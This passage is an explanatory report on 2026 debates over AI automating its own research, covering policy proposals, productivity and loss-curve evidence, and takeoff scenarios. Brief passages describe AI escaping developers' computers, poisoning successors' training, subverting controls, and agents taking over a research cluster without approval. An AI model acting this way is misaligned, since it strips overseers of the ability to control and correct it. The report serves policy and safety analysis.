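Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, giving evaluators access. This could raise p in the two-company game, because evaluators inside a company are much more likely than outsiders to notice a hidden training run. But access alone does not slow development. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", and the parts of the plan that would do so still depended on other companies and on governments.

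### Three dangers and three priorities

On 28 September some of the same people joined academics in a paper for policymakers by Chan and colleagues, whose model of a software intelligence explosion appeared earlier. The 22 researchers include Pachocki, Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They describe three dangers.

Society might fail to keep up with advances in AI. In computer security, AI could speed up both attacks and defences, since almost all of the work happens on computers. In biology, it could help design a vaccine as quickly as a virus, but the virus would spread by itself while people still had to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time. Models that can help make a biological weapon might also arrive before the safeguards that would stop them from doing so.

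Another danger is the loss of human oversight. Misaligned models might poison the training of their successors. They might also escape their developers' computers and form networks that people cannot shut down. Chan and colleagues think that, at the extreme, this could lead to human extinction.

The paper's remaining danger is that a few people could gain too much power. Courts, rival parties and other countries can restrain a government only while nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. A country with a small lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. If AI did those jobs, fewer people would be able to refuse.

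Chan and colleagues say that none of this is certain. AI might become superhuman in a few areas long before others, which would give people more time, and it might also speed up safety research. But they want governments to prepare, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun.

Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and how people supervise the systems used in important research decisions. Companies could also report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, which would help settle the argument over whether chips or people limit progress. Governments could place inspectors inside frontier companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and banks.

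The second priority is to develop ways to pace and steer the process. A government might require good monitoring before a company expands its automated research, or limit the rise in capabilities over a given period. It could also require some AI research systems to run on networks with no outside connection. A limit on capabilities would be hard to write, as Anthropic found when it tried to define a threshold for itself. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

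Third, governments should prepare to adapt. They could write emergency plans, fund defences against biological attacks and give citizens AI tools for detecting official misconduct. These measures would take years to put in place, but most of them, like better reporting, would be useful even if AI progress never accelerated. The case for strict limits on research depends much more on how likely an intelligence explosion is.

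### Warning while racing

The companies whose leaders gave these warnings were also competing to automate research, and they might benefit commercially from the warnings. Investors may want a stake in a company that expects to transform the world, and large companies can afford regulations that would ruin small ones. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, so the statement was not simply a protest by staff.

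Other facts fit this explanation less well. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 kept their names off the public list and so gained no attention for themselves. One of them, who works at Anthropic, complained that many outsiders still think talk of AI's abilities might be marketing. This person wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond their control in two years or in four. A company can also profit from a true warning, so its motives are a reason to check the evidence rather than ignore it.

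In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The signatories accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if other companies did not. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

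Amodei had already answered this kind of criticism in September. He wrote that Anthropic had long faced accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He argued that a careful company that refused to build powerful AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He thought Anthropic could push its competitors to compete on safety too if it built powerful AI carefully and succeeded commercially.

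This reply has the same structure as the two-company game, in which racing is the best choice for each side. Its weakness is that any company could give it at any time, including one that never intended to slow down. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its intentions. Examples are OpenAI's two-week pause, the computing power it uses for monitoring, and Anthropic's offer to let evaluators in. Neither company has lost its place near the front by taking these steps.

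On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

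Axios did not say how many employees held these views, so "many" could mean a small share of either workforce. Anthropic's point about internal models matters more, because a model withheld from the public could still help build the next one.

### What governments had done by December

The Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules for AI. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explains why, using the logic of the two-company game: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead, he said, nothing else would matter. This is an argument against slowing down alone, which the July signatories had not requested, and it does not apply to their proposal to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers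 around the world had mixed reactions to Amodei's essay and disagreed on how to balance safety and innovation.

Other proposals were more detailed. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving no chips for training or for AI researchers.

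Existing laws did much less. California and New York had passed transparency laws for frontier AI, and the European Union had a code of practice for general-purpose models. Chan and colleagues concluded in September that the mandatory reporting rules then in force either did not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or did not specify what companies had to measure. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had warned in July that rules applying only to public models could push the most advanced systems into private use, where few people could examine them, without slowing frontier development at all.

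The main new step in the United States was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could use these standards to examine how a company supervises AI that does its research, but in early December it was unclear whether the standards would require such an examination.

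## August to December 2026: evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI progress

Amodei had based his call for a slowdown partly on the claim that AI was already speeding up its own progress. People often defend this claim with figures for how much code Claude writes or how long OpenAI's agents run, but they tend to run three different claims together:

- AI does more of the work. Company records of who or what carried out each task can show this.
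- Researchers produce more. To show this, someone has to compare their output with what the same people would have produced without AI, to the same standard.
- Capability rises faster. This takes a record of models' abilities over several years and some way to find out why the trend changed.

Any of these can be true without the next. A company could hand all its coding to AI and get no more results, because it still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. Capability could also improve faster because the company bought more chips or its staff had good ideas. In a July note on measuring AI agents, METR (2026) points out that working out how much progress AI caused also requires estimating what human research and training compute contributed. Capability is also a late signal, since it can be seen only once a model is finished.

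Even a large gain in each researcher's productivity can mean a modest gain in total research. In the middle case from the growth models, people make up a third of the research input and compute two thirds. If every researcher became four times as productive, total research effort would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Doubling their productivity would raise it by only 26 per cent.

### How much more researchers produce

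The best-known test of AI's effect on productivity is METR's trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

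AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The developers' mistake is still relevant because most later figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, alongside the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March. If these people overestimated AI's help by the same factor as the developers in the trial, about 1.5, the fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold, and a reported gain of 1.4 times would be no gain at all. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error, but the calculation gives an idea of how far off such surveys could be.

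METR's *Notes* page summarises a calculation by Kwa that uses the rise in merged code rather than people's impressions. Under standard economic assumptions, the calculation suggests that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

Benchmarks have a similar problem with quality. In March 2026 METR reported that when recent AI agents write code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark, maintainers of open-source projects would reject roughly half of those changes. If an agent passes on 80 of 100 problems, a maintainer might accept its work on only about 40. METR warns against reading the scores directly as a measure of usefulness. A developer who tells the agent what is wrong with a change may get an acceptable version on the next attempt, though that takes some of the developer's time.

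Together, these results make it likely that researchers at the leading companies now produce substantially more with AI than without it, but probably less than four times as much.

### Can an agent carry out a whole research project?

Most tests of AI research use tasks that a computer can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead use what they call a "shadow evaluation". They give an agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote the paper then review the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

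They used two papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments and internet access.

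The agents handled the engineering almost entirely alone. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The researchers who wrote the original papers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

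The agents did badly once their first ideas ran into problems. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of open exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying something new, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Its human reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail.

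Both agents could get feedback from an AI reviewer. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used real data where the first had mostly relied on artificial changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for the paper.

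Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have done better in that time. By December, the tested models were no longer the strongest. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's best model at the time because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

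Another test, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), had similar results in October. Two AI models produced a total of 20 reviews of five papers by research agents. None of the reviews clearly recommended acceptance at a main conference, although most placed the work at or near the level of a smaller workshop. The reviewers rated the papers much higher for correctness than for novelty or clarity. AI reviewers are weaker judges than researchers who have worked on the same question, but they found the same strengths and weaknesses.

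These results are evidence that agents could not fully automate open-ended research in mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence on whether researchers produce more with agents' help. A person who checked on the personas agent after five hours could have told it to test its other two methods, but the experiment excluded that kind of help by design. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions and how much on steadily improving a metric.

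### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most striking evidence that progress has accelerated comes from a number OpenAI had kept private. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the piece that did:

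loss = average of −ln(probability of the piece that came next)

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code, where a lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct piece of code a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.92. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 per cent, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

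Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

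Some of this could come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how its models divide text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the later models would look worse than they were and the curve would look flatter before 2026.

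The starting point also makes the change look larger. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, because OpenAI had made most of its progress through reinforcement learning and written reasoning. OpenAI had reached a lower loss in early 2025 with GPT-4.5, a larger model, and GPT-5.5 only matched it approximately a year later. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore just brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached.

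In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI doing the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called "Spud", which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years' worth of ordinary human ideas at once, and then trained a few larger models on chips it hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

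The timing supports gw for the first part of the fall. A model that appeared in February or March must have finished most of its training earlier, and the ideas in it were older still. According to OpenAI's own figures, its agents worked less than its staff until June. So AI can't have contributed much research to the models at the bend in the curve. It could have contributed more to the models that came after the summer, but the curve has only a few models from that period.

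Pachocki also seems to expect AI's largest effect on pretraining to come later. He wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in about five or six months at the recent rate, compared with around three years at the old one.

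### Whether models' abilities have risen faster

Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that, among models with public weights, scores at the same loss rise about half as fast as scores at the frontier (range 35 to 75 per cent).

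These scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index is closer than loss to what people mean by capability, but how much improvement a point represents depends on the statistical model behind the index, so points can rise steadily even if ability does not.

The highest score recorded by Epoch AI rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to about 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. In November, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of about 23 points a year since March. The scores are uncertain by around three points. An error of that size in either the March or the November score would change the later rate by more than four points a year, but it would still be faster than the earlier rate.

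The index has not accelerated nearly as sharply as OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in a note on 5 December. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so better pretraining need not raise scores in proportion.

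The index had accelerated once before, in 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, increased reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, uses a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain the 2024 change, so progress can speed up a lot without them.

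The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks the same may apply to Anthropic. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, a change many people credit to coding agents. If coding agents had added a second acceleration, nostalgebraist would expect some company to be improving about four times as fast as it originally did. But each company's rate of improvement seems to have doubled only once, which might mean that Anthropic got the benefits of reasoning models later.

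That is a serious objection, but the two changes could have different causes even if they were about the same size. There is also more than one reasonable way to read Anthropic's data. In its October assessment, METR plotted Anthropic's public and unreleased models on a related index and rejected the idea of only a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. A larger model could explain the jump. You would expect the steeper slope if Mythos then helped with research, although more chips could also have produced it.

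### More chips or better methods?

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of the training compute had typically been too high.

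This changes how outsiders should interpret the record of algorithmic progress, which they usually calculate as the improvement that training compute can't explain. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a model as good as one that would have needed 16 × 10^26 with old methods. Its methods have become sixteen times as efficient, but outsiders who believe it used 4 × 10^26 will conclude that they became only four times as efficient.

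Kaplan's figures therefore make it less likely that bigger training runs explain Anthropic's recent progress. More compute could still explain it, because researchers also need chips to find better methods, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024. A company could keep those runs the same size and still speed up its research by running far more experiments.

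Some methods, like the transformer, also help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so a company can gain from a method it already knows just by adding chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts companies' own estimates of progress only slightly, because he guesses they measure it every few months, and compute doesn't change much in that time.

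Kaplan's figures also don't show which ideas came from people and which came from Claude. An engineer might have thought of a more efficient method and had Claude test it in a day, or Claude might have proposed the method. Both would appear as algorithmic progress. In the first case, AI would still have sped up the research, but the company would depend on people for the next idea.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

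Even if AI is speeding up progress, it may not be doing so enough to keep the acceleration going by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors try to calculate how much would be enough. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if it would continue without more people, more chips or any other growth in outside inputs. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to be above 1:

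1. The return to research, or how much a given increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. The increase in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher. This is the least certain quantity.
3. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

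The product reaches 1 if the second quantity is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. At that value, a model that scores one point higher lets a company do about 15 per cent more research, which produces enough algorithmic progress to add roughly another point, and so on.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI gave researchers no net help at first and made them four times as productive by 2026, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

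The 9 per cent figure is a high estimate, because Anthropic's staff probably overestimated the fourfold gain and because that gain covers only the human part of research. If people make up a third of the input, total research effort rose by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per point.

An average can also hide a recent rise. If productivity rose to 1.3 times its original level over the first eight points and to 4 times that original level over the next eight, the rate over the second half would be 15 per cent per point, which is the threshold. Some increase like this is plausible because the first coding agents were much less useful than those of 2026.

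The threshold is also uncertain. The paper includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the generous estimate. But research effort may also have grown much faster. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 31 per cent.

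In a July summary for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold can still matter a lot. At 9 per cent per point, an extra point from any source would lead to about 0.6 of another, which would lead to 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. Progress could therefore become much faster than it would be without AI and still slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

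An acceleration might also be limited to work in which AI can test each change, such as improving training code. Some of these gains have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI starts to improve whatever is holding progress back.

### Measurements that would settle more of it

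The most useful data on whether AI is speeding up AI progress are inside the AI companies, and public contests give outsiders only limited evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people and AI agents compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records. METR (2026) warns that the records leave out the ideas that failed and that a model with 124 million weights may have little in common with one a thousand times larger.

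In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. They also want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues have a similar list, aimed at the threshold. The most informative measurements would be:

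| Measurement | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Whether larger training runs explain faster progress |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI agents | How fast total research effort has grown |
| Share of adopted improvements that AI found | Whether the ideas came from people or AI |
| How researchers divide their time | Whether agents free people for research or mostly give them more to check |
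| Output of teams that get extra AI or extra chips at random | How much each one causes |

The experiment in the last row, which resembles the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, would provide the strongest evidence but would be expensive. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would have the same problem as other self-reports, though managers may at least know whether they are short of researchers or compute.

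The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, argued in a January 2026 report that new evidence may not settle the dispute, because people interpret it through different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, if agents write nearly all the code, someone who thinks most research is engineering can take that as a sign that full automation is close, while someone who thinks research taste is the main obstacle can still expect progress to level off.

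The capability trend is especially easy to misread. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models feedback between generations of AI with a number like k in Fermi's reactor, where each development cycle corresponds to a round of neutrons and the feedback amplifies itself if the number is above 1. If the number were 1.1, the effect would take about seven cycles to double, or almost two years at three months per cycle, so the feedback could become self-amplifying well before it was visible in a graph. More chips or better human ideas can also produce rapid progress while the number is still below 1.

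## How the 2026 warnings differ from the general worry about fast takeoff

The worry about fast takeoff concerns how quickly AI capability increases, while the 2026 warnings also concern who does the research. A graph of AI capability can show that progress has sped up without showing whether people or AI systems did the research.

### The two claims

The takeoff claim is that once AI reaches roughly human level, it will go far beyond that level before society can react. The claim would be true whatever caused the rise. For example, an economist applying Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff would need to know world output but not how anyone built the AI.

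The 2026 concern is that a few companies are handing the work of building frontier models to AI, and that this could do harm in three ways:

- Speed: new abilities arrive faster than people can prepare for them.
- Lost oversight: people can no longer understand or correct the way a company builds its models.
- Private power and knowledge: a few people control systems, or know of dangers, that nobody outside the company can check.

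*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at which experts discussed reduced oversight and reduced time to react as separate risks. Only reduced time to react requires a fast takeoff. Fist and Khan make the same distinction in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* and add that either risk could lead to concentrated power. They also separate forecasts of automation from forecasts of speed. They cite a simple METR model in which AI has automated more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, but in August they thought it was unclear how much this would speed up progress.

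Speed does make the other two dangers worse. According to Fist and Khan, companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If research became ten times as fast, a two-month delay would leave outsiders behind by as much progress as now takes 20 months. But a company that never released its research model would leave outsiders behind at any pace. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed called internal-only deployment a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

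Oversight also depends partly on speed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an "oversight gap" between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents widen the gap by producing more work to check, and faster progress widens it further, because the decision to train a new model matters more when each model is a bigger step. Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time on supervision, though they might spend it on making models more capable. AI could therefore do most of the research without people losing oversight, but only if companies choose to pay for that oversight.

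### Four cases

One way to test the distinction is to vary the speed of progress and the amount of research AI does separately:

| | Progress stays steady | Capability rises fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research | Lost oversight, private power and knowledge | All three dangers |
| People do most of the research | The ordinary risks of better AI | Too little time to adapt |

Suppose that by 2030 agents do 95 per cent of a company's research, but its models improve no faster than they did in 2025. Toner and colleagues call something close to this a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but the results are too small to compound. Society would then have years to get used to each new ability.

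The company, however, might no longer know why its models behave as they do. *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers have found some unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data. With a new model every three months, such a trait could pass through twelve generations in three years, even if development did not speed up. Employees may also know less about each other's work. One Anthropic employee recalled that asking colleagues for small favours had created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster, but it replaces a request to a colleague.

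A limit on how fast capability may rise would not help here, because this company would never reach the limit. It would help more if the company kept records of which decisions AI made, let outside auditors examine those records, and had people repeat some of the important experiments. IFP recommends laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would be useful even if progress were slow. Steady progress would also give the company time to correct its mistakes, provided somebody noticed them.

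The opposite case is a sudden jump in capability while people still do the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a world in which a single key insight takes AI directly from far below human level to human level or beyond. Unused chips could allow a similar jump. A company might own 160,000 chips but be able to train a model on only 10,000 of them because its training software fails on anything larger. If an engineer fixed the software, the next run could use 16 times as much computing power. At their recent rate, software improvements alone would take 18 months to have the same effect. OpenAI's pretraining gains in early 2026 may be a mild example of such a jump, if the LessWrong user gw is right that the company applied two years of human ideas at once.

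In this case the researchers would know what they had changed, but they might not know what the new model would do, since nobody writes its weights by hand. The main danger would be that a model good enough to help design a virus arrived before the safeguards and vaccines were ready. The company would also have a valuable secret, though any employee who understands a simple idea can take it elsewhere.

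Nobody could foresee such a jump from figures on how much research AI does. Governments would need to have emergency plans and biological defences already in place, and companies would need to test a new model before using it even internally. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. That reason for pacing applies however the new abilities arise. But pacing would be hard to organise after a cheap discovery, because every rival with enough chips could use the idea as soon as it leaked.

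If AI does most of the research and capability also rises fast, each danger makes the other worse. People have more work to check, less time to check it, and more to lose from each mistake. Fist and Khan cannot rule out that jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity could happen every week or even every day. Toner and colleagues warn that enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the systems began to operate outside the company.

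This is the case in which pacing automated research is most justified. Fist and Khan would first identify the research activities that pose severe risks, then encourage companies to move people and chips from those activities to safety research, defences and useful applications. They argue that this need not slow innovation overall. But it would require close monitoring, because researchers whose model is restricted can switch to other models, as they did at OpenAI in August. One reader of the article saw a contradiction in the plan, because Fist and Khan also want the United States to extend its lead in AI, which presumably means making frontier models more capable.

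If people do most of the research and progress is steady, the dangers are those of any powerful technology that keeps improving. Criminals could still misuse models, workers could lose their jobs, and a company could build a misaligned system. Ordinary regulation has its best chance of working in this case, because the rules would still be current when parliaments passed them.

Some plausible futures fall between these cases. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people would remain central to the research even during something like a fast takeoff. The leading companies were also in between in late 2026. AI carried out much of the research while people still chose its direction, and capability was rising faster than before but not explosively.

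### A point-by-point comparison

| | Fast takeoff | AI-assisted development |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | In the classic version, one program that rewrites itself | A company's people, agents and computers together |
| Main evidence | Analogies, growth models and capability trends | Company records, tests of agents and incidents |
| Whether it needs a sudden jump | It needs a rapid rise, though this can be smooth | No |
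| Who can observe it | Anyone, once powerful AI is in wide use | Mainly company staff and the auditors they let in |
| What would count against it | Years of steady progress after AI matches human researchers | People finding faults as reliably as before while AI does most of the work |

A company can improve its research without a smarter model, for example by clearing a backlog in code review. Anthropic thinks the ability to spot and fix such bottlenecks may become the most important skill for any organisation. This kind of process is easier to interrupt than a program rewriting itself, because managers have to approve budgets and people have to run the data centres. But this protection lasts only as long as people control the machines, and in July agents took control of a research cluster without a manager's approval.

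The evidence for AI-assisted development is much better than anything Good or Hanson had. A reader convinced by it has reason to believe that the companies are automating research, but much less reason to expect an intelligence explosion, which nobody has yet observed.

How long a takeoff lasts also depends on where the measurement starts. Davidson's 2023 model gave about an even chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to 100 per cent in less than three years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a chance of about 30 per cent when only AI research tasks are counted. The numbers differ because Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy. A takeoff that seems short to the public could therefore be the last part of a longer process inside the companies.

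Outsiders can see little of that earlier part. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In August, Fist and Khan noted that Epoch AI's index, the main public index of AI capability, showed no recent acceleration, although it did show acceleration by November. Either the signatories knew something the index had not yet captured, or they were worried about more than the current pace.

Public tests may also give little warning of full automation. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They point out that much of the evidence about those levels might appear only shortly before AI could do all the tasks.

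AI research could also be automated long before there are large effects elsewhere. An AI that is excellent at improving AI might still need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, to become good at developing drugs or running a factory. The delay would give governments more time to respond, but they would be less likely to know they needed to, because the economy would still look normal.

Different findings would weaken each claim. If experiments showed that a million extra AI researchers are useless without more chips, a software intelligence explosion would be much less likely, but supervising the existing agents would be just as hard. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say it would be worrying if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while people also found more defects in AI's work. Finding fewer defects as such decisions increased would be reassuring, unless reviewers had become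 worse at finding them. A company could check this by planting faults in its own code and data and counting how many the reviewers caught. If they caught 90 per cent both when AI did a fifth of the work and when it did four fifths, that would be good evidence against a loss of oversight, regardless of how much capability had grown in the meantime.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

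The companies' research is also only one possible cause of a takeoff. In "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion", published by Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which can run more or better AI.
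- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

The software loop alone could cause a "software intelligence explosion". The software and chip technology loops together could cause an "AI-technology intelligence explosion", and all three loops together could cause a "full-stack" one.

The 2026 warnings are mainly about the software loop, which AI companies can run inside their own data centres without waiting for new hardware. Chan and colleagues also focus on this loop, but add that AI already helps design chips and that better robots could eventually help make them.

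The chip loops would involve far more people and places. Manufacturers would have to order equipment, build factories and find electricity, all of which are hard to hide. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries. People could still lose oversight, because engineers might not understand a chip that AI had designed, but outsiders would be much more likely to notice that something unusual was happening.

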